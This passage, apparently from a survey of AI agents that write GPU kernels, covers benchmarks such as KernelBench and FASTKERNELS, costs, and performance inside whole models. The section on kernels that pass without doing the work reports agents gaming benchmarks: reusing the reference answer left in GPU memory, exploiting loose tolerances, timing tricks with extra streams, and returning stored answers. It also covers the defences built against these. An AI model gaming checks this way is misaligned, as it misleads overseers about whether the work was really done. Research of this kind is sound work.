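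The agent based another change on profiler output. The threads that rescale the output had run out of registers and were spilling values into slower memory, while the softmax threads had registers to spare. The agent moved eight registers per thread group from the softmax threads to the others, for a gain of 2.1% on non-causal attention.

This is expert-level work, but the agent's documents included the source code of FlashAttention-4, which experts had spent months on. An agent writing kernels for a new architecture would have no such starting point.

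Two further tests come closer to that case. In the first, the agent spent seven days on Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention operation with a fixed-size table much like the invented one, and its kernel ran up to 4.1 times faster than a library that specialists maintain. In the second, which used older H100 chips and allowed about 11 hours per task, the agent beat the expert reference on 60% of the test cases for one type of attention and on only 10.5% for another.

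The supervising routine mattered more than the manuals. In 24-hour runs on one attention task, the full system produced a kernel that took 18.4 microseconds. The kernel took 18.8 microseconds without the manuals and example code, and 34.6 without the supervising routine. Stalled agents tended to fix one compilation error only to expose another, or to alternate between fast but incorrect kernels and correct but slow ones.

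Human guidance did not obviously help at a kernel contest held with the 2026 MLSys conference. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, reports that its fully autonomous entry won the Gated DeltaNet category and its entry in which people worked with the agent came second. This is one team's result at one contest, but people may no longer add much to the tuning once the task and tests are in place.

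### Training a model on kernel tasks

Developers can also improve the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model writes many kernels, the harness scores them, and training makes high-scoring code more likely. Dai and colleagues trained CUDA Agent this way. According to gmagazine, the training set has 6,000 tasks, most of them pairs of operations, and leaves out anything too similar to KernelBench. The model is instructed to keep revising its kernel until it is at least 5% faster than torch.compile.

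Training a model to imitate good kernels can also help. METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels its agents had found, which closed almost all of the gap to a stronger reasoning model on 14 harder tasks. But AVO and CompoundingKernel both used general models without further training, so a lab can get fast kernels without first training a specialized model. Faulty tests also do more harm when they are used in training, because the model can learn to repeat a trick that earns a high score.

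### Kernels that pass without doing the work

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented an evolutionary kernel agent from Sakana AI. The agent translated PyTorch operations into CUDA, then showed several language models up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked them for a better one. Sakana AI reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52x across those tasks and speed-ups of 50x or more on a few operations.

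Outsiders examined the published kernels within days. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user discovered that some of them avoided the correctness check. By 24 February Sakana had admitted in a statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other loopholes in the tasks (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

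Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common exploit of this kind. The harness runs the reference implementation, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The candidate kernel is then allocated the same memory for its output and computes nothing. The harness reads the correct answer from that memory and records a running time close to zero. METR had described a suspected case on 14 February, six days before Sakana's report, after noticing a solution that was much too fast.

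Sakana's researchers returned to the problem that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer agent on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, well ahead of Kevin-32B, another group's model trained on kernels by reinforcement learning. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded every task with a known loophole. Their stricter harness varies the inputs and starting weights, times kernels in several ways, and tests backward as well as forward kernels. In those tests, the agent's forward kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, with smaller gains on the backward ones.

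Besides the memory-reuse loophole, some tests have tolerances so loose that they accept wrong answers. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* gives the example of a softmax over rows of 393,216 entries. The outputs in each row add up to one, so a typical output is about 0.0000025, but the test allowed an error of 0.01. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass, and two generated kernels did pass without doing the work. Nobody had trained the model on this test or otherwise pushed it towards the loophole.

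Other tests use too narrow a range of inputs. METR removed 45 of 250 KernelBench tasks for faults like this. One type of task took the average of a softmax, which is the same number whatever the input, so a kernel could pass by returning a constant. The danger is greater for a new architecture because nobody has yet learned which inputs cause trouble, such as those that trigger the clip in the running memory.

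A kernel can also appear faster than it is. GPUs can process several queues of work, known as streams, at the same time. If the harness times one stream and the candidate does its arithmetic on another, the timer stops before the arithmetic is finished. METR discarded 17 solutions that used extra streams because it could not time them reliably. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, lists a subtler version in which the kernel returns an object that looks like an array but computes its contents only when they are read.

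### The checks since then

A harness can reject any kernel that appears to run faster than the chip physically allows. The matrix multiplication above needs at least 0.14 milliseconds on an H100, so a faster result must be an error or a trick. Hari and colleagues flagged every kernel that ran more than 10% faster than such a limit, but this caught few of the cheating kernels because most skipped only part of the work and still had believable times.

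They therefore added a language model that reads each kernel alongside a description of what it should do, and a tool that detects kernels that only call PyTorch library functions. Without these filters, GPT-5.2's average speed-up in one set-up would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. The strongest model also cheated in more sophisticated ways, often returning stored answers, which weaker models rarely managed. Once one attempt had found a shortcut, later attempts tended to inherit it. Telling the model not to cheat was unreliable. When Hari and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, the number of attempts flagged as cheating fell in two set-ups and rose in two others, in one case from 50 to 95.

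Newer benchmarks include more of these defences. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses a hidden set of tests and had two language models review 453 kernels that still looked fast after those tests. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), an Nvidia benchmark, fixes the chip's clock speed during timing and scores each kernel against the hardware limit. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) places the kernel inside a real serving framework and measures response time and the accuracy of the whole model. A kernel that returned stale results would soon corrupt the model's output, and it cannot access the timer because the timer runs in a separate process.

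Databricks designed Proteus around the checker. Li, Khudia and Jin explain in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* that some early winning kernels had reused compiled code from previous attempts. Others replayed a recorded batch of GPU commands while the baseline issued each command separately. Proteus now clears leftover code, compares several timers, keeps some tests hidden, and flags speed-ups of more than about 100 times. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B model, it produced individual kernels 1.8 to 5.2 times faster than the best in vLLM.

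Some of that gain comes from specialisation. In one Gated DeltaNet task, the best kernel was 1.6 times faster than the baseline, but only for one batch size and table shape. The serving code therefore has to choose the right kernel for each request. A new architecture would need many such kernels, each with its own tests.

Li and colleagues conclude that validation limits the speed of their system, because kernels are easy to draft but need repeated runs on real GPUs to validate. Qu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more than a thousand agents running at once. A single repair to their harness raised the number of kernels evaluated per hour 3.6 times. People could not have reviewed the kernels instead, since the median one is about 7,000 lines long. Automatic stress tests caught real faults, including a kernel that gave correct answers on every ordinary shape but overflowed on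 extreme values. The team replaced it with a safe version that ran at less than a third of its speed.

### What a kernel costs

Published cost data are incomplete. METR spent up to $35 per agent run in early 2025, while companies often pay human engineers thousands of dollars for a kernel. With the cheapest capable model, the optimised program had to run for an average of 27 hours on an H100 to recover the cost of the work. Paying a human engineer makes sense only for code that runs far longer, so agents make it worthwhile to optimise code for small projects that nobody would have paid an expert to work on.

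Harder targets take more GPU time. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes a project by Nvidia and the coding company Cursor in which a planning agent divided 235 problems among workers. The system ran for three weeks on 27 B200s, or about 58 GPU-hours per problem. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, that is $290 per problem, plus the cost of the model calls. AVO's week on attention took at least 168 GPU-hours, or $840 at the same rate. Two weeks of an expert's time costs $12,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes elsewhere.

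People still have to build the harness. METR put about four engineer-weeks into its project, or roughly $24,000 at $6,000 a week. Spread over some 220 tasks, that comes to about $110 per task, three times the most it spent on an agent run. A team with one new architecture and a few dozen kernels would spread the cost over fewer tasks, although it could reuse much of an existing harness.

METR (2026) observes that agents outperform people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, because extra spending on agents brings diminishing returns sooner. Its evidence includes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1% gain in speed in that contest took people about 16 hours, or $2,500, and that they spent most of this time on ideas that failed.

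The limit is moving quickly, however. In February 2025, METR guessed that a leading lab spends about five engineer-years optimising each architecture just for serving. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AVO to adapt its attention kernel to a variant in which several queries share the same keys and values. AVO took about 30 minutes, and the adapted kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

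## What kernel benchmarks show, alone and inside whole models

The agent that wrote a faster kernel than FlashAttention-4 in half an hour was adapting a finished kernel, on a task its developers had picked. A rebuild needs kernels for whatever operations the new architecture contains, so benchmarks that cover many different operations are a better guide. Their scores seem to conflict, however. In some 2026 tests, AI models wrote correct kernels for 99% of tasks, while in others they failed most tasks. Some of the kernels ran several times faster than existing code, while others reached only a tenth of the chip's limit. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which model wrote the kernels, what they were compared against, and whether they ran alone or inside a complete model.

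### The first scores

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released KernelBench in February 2025. Of its 250 tasks, 100 are single operations such as a matrix multiplication, 100 are short chains of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 are complete networks, mostly designs from the mid-2010s. The model receives working PyTorch code and has to return something faster. The main score is fast_p:

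fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks)

If a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, and 15 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch, including 4 that are more than twice as fast, its fast_0 is 60%, its fast_1 is 15% and its fast_2 is 4%.

With one attempt per task, the models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. DeepSeek-V3 beat it on 6% of single operations, 4% of chains of operations and 8% of networks. Code from reasoning models crashed less often than code from the others but gave wrong answers just as often. Many of the tasks were too small to time well. Scaling Intelligence Lab later enlarged them, which increased the time for replacing negative numbers with zero from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

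METR reran the test the same month with its tree search. Using three models from the Stanford group's leaderboard, it raised the average speed-up from 1.05 to 1.81 times, and adding the newer o3-mini raised it to 2.01. The average is a geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out, and METR counted every failed task as 1 because an engineer would keep the old code. The Stanford group had spent less than $1 per task, a small fraction of METR's budget, so the early scores reflected the low spending more than the models' ability. METR still warned against concluding that agents could do a kernel engineer's job. The agents were competing against plain PyTorch code, every task ran on one GPU, and the agents did much worse on operations from DeepSeek-V3 than on METR's other recent tasks.

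Newer models have surpassed both results. In May 2026, according to *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 wrote correct kernels for 99% of the single operations, 99% of the chains and 96% of the networks. It had five independent tries at each task, with no search and no error messages. Its best kernels were faster than PyTorch on 52%, 65% and 32% of the tasks in those three groups, and the PyTorch baseline was itself faster than the original one.

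### What a kernel has to beat

That change of baseline matters a lot. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision and doesn't use the tensor cores. Engineers routinely add one line of code that enables them, with a small loss of precision. KernelBench's original baseline left that line out, so a generated kernel could look fast just by using the tensor cores.

*KernelBench-Verified* reports scores for the same kernels with and without the setting. On the chains of operations, GPT-5.5's average speed-up was 1.67 times against the old baseline and 0.88 against the new one. Extra test inputs, which exposed faults such as kernels that worked only on positive numbers, lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the extra inputs had a larger effect, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Over all tasks the average fell from 1.43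 to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested averaged faster than PyTorch at any level. More than a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also needed more memory than the code they replaced, which could stop a large model from fitting on its chips.

PyTorch is still a fairly easy baseline to beat. Turing, a company with its own kernel benchmark, says expert-written code routinely runs at least twice as fast as generic compiler output. In *AgentKernelArena* (2026), the AMD researchers Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues found that agents have a much harder time improving expert code than PyTorch code. They gave complete coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, up to an hour per task on an AMD MI300X. The agents could compile, test and profile their code freely. Some tasks supplied an existing kernel in Triton or in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and others supplied only PyTorch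 code. The ranges below cover eight combinations of agent and model.

| Task | Number of tasks | Average speed-up | Still correct on unseen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a Triton kernel | 148 | 1.01–1.31 | 91–99% |
| Improve a HIP kernel | 24 | 1.33–3.31 | 94–100% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 24 | 2.19–4.64 | 60–90% |

Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM, whose developers had already tuned them for real use. The best agent made them about 1.3 times faster on average. The HIP kernels had more room for improvement, perhaps because Younesian and colleagues had produced the originals with a language model and then reviewed them by hand. The largest gains came from replacing ordinary PyTorch.

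The last column comes from a test that most benchmarks leave out. Younesian and colleagues ran each finished kernel on eight input shapes the agents had never seen, such as a batch of one or a dimension of the prime number 4,003. The percentages count only shapes that the original code could handle. Kernels adapted from existing working code mostly still worked and kept their speed. Kernels written from scratch, which are mostly what a new architecture needs, often had the dimensions the agents had seen built into them. Fixed shapes can be acceptable in training, where an engineer chooses the batch size and text length, but a server has to accept whatever its users send.

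One can also do without a software baseline and compare each kernel with the roofline. An Alibaba team took this approach in Atrex-Bench, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built from recordings of inference clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. They extracted 30 operations in 440 shapes and weighted each operation by its share of GPU time:

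score = Σ (operation's share of GPU time × fraction of the roofline its kernels reach)

An operation with no correct kernel contributes zero. Attention accounts for 36% of the weight and the top five operations for 64%, so an agent can't make up for a slow attention kernel with twenty fast kernels for minor operations.

Six frontier agents took the test. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 10.7% of the roofline, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 5.9%, and the lowest score was 1.2%. The chip was not made by Nvidia, and the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data, so the test partly measures how well they can learn a language.

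The 10.7% also sounds worse than it is. On the median operation that it got right, Opus 4.7's kernel ran at 0.99 times the speed of the kernel Alibaba uses, and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.85 times. Production kernels must therefore fall far short of the roofline on many of these operations too. In one extreme case, an agent later wrote a kernel for an attention step so small that launching kernels takes most of the time. The agent's kernel reached only 0.4% of the roofline but ran 1.27 times as fast as the production version.

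More worryingly, the agents' kernels were slow on operations limited by arithmetic, and the operations with the most weight are mostly of this kind. Opus 4.7's kernels reached a median of 0.9% of the roofline on these operations, compared with 21% on those limited by memory bandwidth. Even GPT-5.5's kernels reached only 7.4% when arithmetic was the limit. To approach that limit, a kernel has to keep the matrix units supplied by loading the next tile while it multiplies the current one, and the agents were bad at arranging this in FlyDSL.

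More support closed much of the gap on a few operations. Yang and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 and the weaker Qwen3.7-Max a profiling loop and a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 optimisation documents. Both models then beat the production kernels on all three operations tested, by 6% to 31%. On one attention operation, Opus 4.7 rose from 28% to 42% of the roofline. The trial was small, with one shape per operation and one timed run, and the library already contained a closely related kernel for one of the three operations.

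### Older models and single attempts

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results of 2026, from a test of five methods on 176 tasks in 15 categories. All five methods failed 72% of the tasks that required fusing operations. They also failed all 30 attempts at quantization, which stores numbers in a few bits with a separate scale factor. The best method wrote correct kernels for 30.7% of tasks, and 46.6% of all the correct kernels ran slower than ordinary PyTorch.

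One of the failures shows why fusion is hard. The task was to take the exponential of every number in an array and average the results. GPU kernels work on blocks of fixed size, so an array of 1,000 numbers might occupy a block of 1,024. The kernel filled the spare places with zeros, which is standard practice for a sum because zeros don't change the total. But it took the exponentials after filling the block, and e⁰ is 1, so each of the 24 spare places added 1 to the total. With typical random inputs, the average would be about 1.5% too high. Each line of the kernel was normal Triton, but combining them this way produced the error. A kernel for the invented running memory could go wrong in the same way, because it also combines several steps in one pass.

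Wang and colleagues found that a task's category predicted correctness nearly three times better than the choice of method did. The methods were weak by 2026 standards, so this may not reflect a limit on what language models can do. The most successful one used DeepSeek-V3.2 with three rounds of revision. An unspecified version of Claude had a single pass, and the others included a small model trained for Triton. Models can differ greatly on identical tasks. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 single-operation tasks, while the best open-weight model tested did so for 30%. GPT-5.6 also solved seven of the eight convolutions, the sliding-window operations in image models, and none of the open-weight models solved any. Those models had at most 32 billion parameters and were not recent, so this comparison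 is weak evidence about the best open models of 2026.

The type of feedback also matters. Over the three rounds in KernelBenchX, the share of the DeepSeek agent's kernels that were correct rose from 18% to 31%, but the average speed-up of the correct kernels fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times. The kernels it repaired were slower than those that had worked from the start. Most of the agent's edits were small repairs. Error messages can help a model fix a broken kernel, but they don't show why a working one is slow. A profiler does, which is probably one reason agents that have one keep improving for hours.

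Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out after the tests of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 described above. In a funding application on Manifund, the developer of an independent benchmark that shares KernelBench's name reports that Fable 5 wrote the first genuine "megakernel" on the benchmark's site, a kernel that does the work of a whole sequence of kernels in a single launch. It ran 18.7 times faster than the reference code, but that doesn't show it would beat expert code. The developer has an obvious interest in making the benchmark look important, but publishes the full record of every run and has disqualified several impressive results for cheating.

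### From fast kernels to faster models

Nearly all of these tests time one piece of code alone. Users benefit only if the whole model runs faster, which depends on whether the new kernels work inside it. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests kernels both alone and inside whole models. It breaks 47 models, from chatbots and linear-attention designs to image generators and robot controllers, into 108 single operations, 155 fused operations and 74 complete layers. With the 47 whole models, that makes 384 tasks. Each piece has nearly the same interface as its counterpart in a production library such as vLLM, so an engineer can copy a new kernel directly into the library. The library's own code is the baseline for speed.

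While building the benchmark, Oliaro and colleagues had an agent reimplement every architecture in Hugging Face's Transformers library using only the benchmark's operations. The results matched the originals for 472 of 499 architectures, and only five needed an operation that was missing. Each architecture was checked with only a few forward passes, sometimes with random weights. Still, the result suggests that most published architectures combine a fairly small set of operations in new ways, and that a typical rebuild would need few new kernels. A more radical architecture would need more, and such architectures may well be rare in the library because existing software runs them badly.

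On Nvidia's B200, five agents then tried to speed up 132 operations from 11 of the models. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5 and Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol. KDA and AKO, two harnesses that did well at the MLSys 2026 kernel contest, also ran Claude Opus 5. Dr. Kernel is a small model trained on kernel tasks. The runs took about 6,900 agent-hours in total, far more than in most benchmarks. Claude Code, KDA and AKO typically spent between 7 and 12 hours on each operation.

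With that much time, four of the five agents wrote correct kernels for nearly every operation, with average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times over the production code, depending on the agent and the size of the piece. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, but the model could not compile or time anything before answering. Codex spent under two hours on a typical operation and did about as well as Claude Code on many operations, so feedback from compiling and timing probably matters more than the number of hours.

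Oliaro and colleagues next took the kernels from each agent that were correct and at least as fast as the originals, and put them into the 11 models to process real requests. Each agent supplied two sets of kernels, which made 110 trials. Only 22 (20%) ran correctly at first. In the other trials, the researchers identified faulty kernels from the error report or by process of elimination, and removed them until the model worked or they ran out of attempts. The table gives the results for each agent's first set. "Kernels kept" counts a kernel once for every model that uses it.

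| Agent | Speed-up of single operations | Speed-up of whole layers | Kernels kept | Models working, of 11 | End-to-end speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 1.64 | 3.05 | 160 of 171 | 11 | 1.13 |
| AKO | 1.84 | 6.48 | 117 of 190 | 7 | 1.15 |
| Claude Code | 1.81 | 4.74 | 85 of 175 | 6 | 1.09 |
| Codex | 1.62 | 2.92 | 33 of 153 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93 | 0.97 | 31 of 53 | 9 | 0.98 |

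The last column averages only over the models that worked. Dr. Kernel kept nine models working largely because it had few winning kernels to insert into them.

Across both sets, Oliaro and colleagues identified why 245 kernels failed. The most common cause, in 127 cases, was a crash on input shapes the kernel had not been run on before. A server mixes requests at different stages, so the number of tokens it processes changes from step to step. The researchers had recorded 87,700 distinct combinations of settings and input shapes in the 11 models, but the isolated test used at most five per operation.

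Another 84 kernels conflicted with torch.compile, which production servers run on the whole model. It has to trace every operation in advance, but some kernels called C++ code that it could not trace, and others hard-coded a batch size that had to stay variable. Seven more kernels hung or would not load.

The remaining 27 ran without raising an error but gave wrong results. In one trial, every kernel in an image generator had passed its own test, and the fault showed up only when the complete model ran and produced textures with no picture in them.

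Kernels written by the same agent also sometimes failed when combined. Each agent had tested its layer kernels with the production versions of the smaller operations inside them. When Oliaro and colleagues swapped in the agent's own versions of those operations, 26 of 71 layer kernels stopped giving correct answers. For the second set, they froze the best small kernels first and then had the agents write the larger ones on top of them. This produced 80 correct and faster layer kernels, up from 45. AKO's end-to-end speed-up rose from 1.15 to 1.25 times, the highest in the study, and Codex's rose from 0.96 to 1.10.

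The 20% figure measures untested integration. The agents could test their kernels in isolation but could not run the complete models, so they could not find or fix crashes there. Human engineers would not expect new code to work in a large system the first time either. KDA's results also suggest that a better process prevents many of the failures. KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code, but makes it plan first and has GPT-5.6 review the work. It kept 94% of its kernels, compared with 49% for Claude Code, even though Claude Code did better on isolated speed.

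End-to-end gains remain small even after the faulty kernels are removed. Part of the isolated speed-up was probably never available to the complete model. Production servers already use torch.compile to fuse small operations, and they replay recorded sequences of GPU commands to avoid the overhead of launching them one by one. A kernel that saves the same overhead in isolation gains little there. Isolated speed-ups can also depend heavily on which other kernels are active. In the detection model YOLOv10, one large block ran 30 times faster with Claude Code's kernel, but only 7 times faster once the agent's smaller kernels were active inside it.

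Language models gained the least, staying within 6% of their speed with production kernels. For comparison, vLLM's own developers made the median model about 7% faster on the B200 in the four months before the test. Speedups were larger where the rewritten operations took most of the running time, reaching 2.2 times on YOLOv10, 1.7 times on the protein-structure model OpenFold3 and 1.5 times on GLA, a linear-attention language model.

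### The share of running time within reach

By Amdahl's law, the end-to-end gain depends on the improved kernels' share of the running time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, from September 2026, measures that share for seven workloads on Nvidia A100s. It classes matrix multiplications, attention and convolutions as already optimal when they run on expert libraries, which leaves mostly activation functions, normalisation, softmax and table lookups for an agent to improve.

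For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a transformer that writes code, that share is 16.8% of the running time when the model answers requests. GPT-5.6 produced verified speed-ups on 22 of the 56 single-operation tasks, with a median of 1.235 times. If it did equally well on this model's operations, the saving would be:

0.168 × (22/56) × (1 − 1/1.235) ≈ 0.013

The whole model would run about 1.3% faster. Even if every operation within reach took no time, the model would run only 1/(1 − 0.168), or about 1.2, times as fast.

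Larger transformers have a smaller share of running time that kernel optimization could reduce, because matrix multiplications take up more of the time. That share was 8.9% in a 70-billion-parameter model. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 16.1% in training, similar to the share when running the model. Another 18.2% of training time went on updating the weights, which already ran at about the limit set by memory bandwidth. The share was much larger in a recommendation model, at 58.2%. GPT-5.6 made one common pattern in such models 6.9 times faster by merging eight table lookups into a single kernel.

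These shares depend on the assumption that agents can't beat expert kernels, which is a little too strict. Nvidia's AVO agent narrowly beat FlashAttention-4, and attention is in the part that we assumed would get no speedup. But nobody has reported close to a twofold speedup there, so the estimate for mature transformers is probably about right.

A new architecture is different because its central operation has no expert kernel yet. If the invented running memory has only a plain kernel, that operation could easily take most of the model's running time, and most of a large speed-up to it would then carry over to the whole model. Existing architectures that engineers have worked on less already show some of this effect. Oliaro and colleagues compared their own benchmark code, before any agent had worked on it, with the standard public software for each model. On ordinary language models, both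 ran at about the same speed. On linear-attention and other newer designs, the benchmark code was 1.45 times as fast on average, ranging from 0.84 times for Jamba to 3.4 times for RetNet.

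## Operations and chips with few examples to copy

A faster kernel would help most with a new architecture's central operation, but that is also where an agent has the least code to copy. Most of the results so far come from operations that programmers have implemented many times in public code, usually for Nvidia chips. When Nvidia's AVO agent beat FlashAttention-4, it had the FlashAttention-4 source code to work from. A sceptic can therefore accept the benchmark scores and still doubt that they are good evidence about a rebuild, arguing that language models have learned the tricks experts worked out for known operations on known chips and will do much worse where nobody has worked any out.

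How the objection applies depends on whether the operation, the chip, or both are new. A lab would normally train a new architecture on the GPUs it already owns, so only the operation is new. A company that designs its own accelerator mostly needs old operations on a chip with hardly any public code. If it designs the accelerator around a new architecture, both are new. Researchers have tested old operations on new chips fairly thoroughly, recent operations on familiar chips to some extent, and new operations on new chips hardly at all.

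### Old operations on unfamiliar chips

*KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models the manuals for three AI accelerators and asked them to write kernels in assembly, the chip's basic instructions. PLENA, a research design run in a simulator, and AMD's NPU each have their own instruction set, while Google's Coral NPU builds on RISC-V, an open instruction set that many other processors use. The 23 machine-learning tasks were all well-known operations, from softmax to complete transformer layers, and each came in five sizes. An agent could search the manual, check its syntax, run the kernel and see which outputs were wrong. It had up to 15 rounds of refinement for a single operation, 20 for a combination such as attention, and 25 for a complete layer.

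OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on all three chips. The table gives its correct kernels, leaving out tasks that a chip does not support.

| Chip | Single operations | Combinations | Complete layers | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLENA | 37 of 50 | 19 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 56% |
| Coral NPU | 34 of 60 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 47% |
| AMD NPU | 16 of 60 | 3 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 17% |

Gemini 3 Flash came second and wrote the only correct complete layer, a small block from an image model. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly failed.

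The correct kernels often ran about as fast as code from the chip's own compiler. On PLENA, the best normalisation kernels ran up to 1.22 times as fast as compiled code, but those for simple activation functions fell to about 0.65 times on large inputs. On the AMD chip, most kernels were within about 20% of the compiled code's speed. The large gains were on the Coral NPU, where several kernels ran two to three times as fast and the image block ran 7.9 times as fast. The compiler's version of that block converted between integers and floating-point numbers in its innermost loop. The agent precomputed the normalisation constants as integers, so the loop needed no conversions.

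However, a young chip's compiler is a weak baseline. Google's Coral team supplied hand-written kernels for one operation, a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel of an image separately. On three sizes, these kernels ran 18 to 32 times as fast as the compiled code. The agent's kernels ran 2.5 times as fast as the compiled code on the smallest size and about half as fast on the other two, so the Coral team's kernels were 8 to 63 times as fast as the agent's.

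Other experiments by Nie and colleagues support the sceptic more directly. On an ordinary RISC-V processor, GPT-5.2 completed all ten tasks. It still succeeded on the two tasks where they took away the instruction manual, so it evidently knew RISC-V already. They also tested models on the low-level assembly of Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia does not document publicly. GPT-5.2 wrote 3 correct kernels in 50 attempts, and the other models wrote none. Almost everyone programs Nvidia's chips in CUDA or Triton, so a model has seen little of the assembly even though the chips are the most familiar of all.

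Good documentation made up for much of this. On four PLENA tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 5 of 20 cases when the manual listed only each instruction's syntax, and in 15 of 20 when it also gave usage examples, timings and a full description of what each instruction does. Seeing one worked example, a kernel for basic attention, also raised GPT-5.2's success from 1 of 5 cases to 4 of 5 on a variant in which all queries share one set of keys and values. The AMD chip had the thinnest instruction manual and the worst results, even though the agents there received a worked example of matrix multiplication. A company introducing its own chip can improve the manual, so the 17% may be partly avoidable.

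These scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. GPT-5.2 is several releases old, and 15 to 25 rounds is far fewer than the hundreds of attempts in most kernel searches. Some failures were also unrelated to the chip. In a side test, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 saved its first draft and stopped without running it.

In one case study, the chip and the task were both new. Diffusion language models fill in many blank positions of a text at once. At each step they predict a token for every blank, keep the predictions with the highest confidence, and predict the rest again. The kernel that makes this selection has to find the most likely token at each position, which the basic PLENA instruction set could not do efficiently. Human designers had already proposed extra instructions for this, but Nie and colleagues withheld them from the agent, which ran Gemini 3 Pro. The agent identified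 the gap and proposed instructions much like the human ones. It wrote a correct kernel after a person gave it the descriptions of the human-designed instructions.

That is encouraging, but it is only one kernel, a person was involved, and there was no expert version to compare its speed with. The kernel also used standard operations, such as finding a maximum, applying a softmax and picking the top few entries.

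### Recent operations on a familiar chip

The kernel contest at the 2026 MLSys conference is closer to what most rebuilds would need. It took its name and baselines from FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for serving language models. According to Oliaro and colleagues, teams had 13 weeks, from 22 January to 24 April, to optimise five kernels for Nvidia's B200. One was for a mixture-of-experts layer, an older design, and the other four came from two recent inventions.

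Two of those kernels were for Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh published in December 2024 and Alibaba used in Qwen3-Next. It keeps a fixed-size table like the invented running memory's, but corrects the table where the invented design clips it:

S ← g (I − β k kᵀ) S + β k vᵀ, then o = Sᵀ q

Here I is the identity matrix and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write. Suppose the key k has length one. Looking up k before the update returns some old value, and looking it up afterwards returns

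g (1 − β) × old value + β v

The new value therefore replaces part of the old one, whereas plain linear attention would add the new value to the old. Without a clip, a kernel can regroup these updates into matrix multiplications.

The other two kernels were for the sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025. An indexer uses little compute to score the relevance of each earlier token and selects the highest-scoring ones. The model then applies attention only to those tokens.

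SyFI, the University of Washington team whose autonomous entry won the Gated DeltaNet category, reports that nobody on the team wrote or edited kernel code for any of its entries. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, first wrote a correct version in Triton, checked it against the PyTorch reference, translated it into CUDA, and then profiled and revised it. The autonomous system also came third in sparse attention. In the team's assisted entry, people gave short directions such as "use tensor cores here" and left the diagnosis and editing to the agent. That entry came second, but assisted and autonomous entries competed in separate tracks, so its placing does not show that human direction made its kernel worse.

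Entrants could also win this category without beating an expert. *Technical Report* (2026), another team's account of its Gated DeltaNet entry, explains that the organisers measured these two kernels against a simple reference implementation. Such a baseline can be very slow. The Baidu team's kernel for reading a prompt ran about 21,000 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, but FlashInfer's existing kernel already ran about 1,500 times as fast as that reference.

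Baidu's results favour human guidance much more clearly. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared kernels from agents working alone with kernels from agents guided by experts. In the guided setup, the agents wrote the candidate kernels, while the experts built the test harness, collected good reference kernels, changed the model or programming language when progress stalled, and decided which versions to keep. Speeds in the table are relative to FlashInfer's kernels.

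| Operator | Agents alone | Agents with experts | Advantage of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 1.03 | 13.70 | 13.25 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.27 | 1.62 | 6.09 |
| Sparse attention, indexer | 3.81 | 18.05 | 4.74 |
| Sparse attention, attention step | 14.54 | 29.68 | 2.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet, generating a reply | 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

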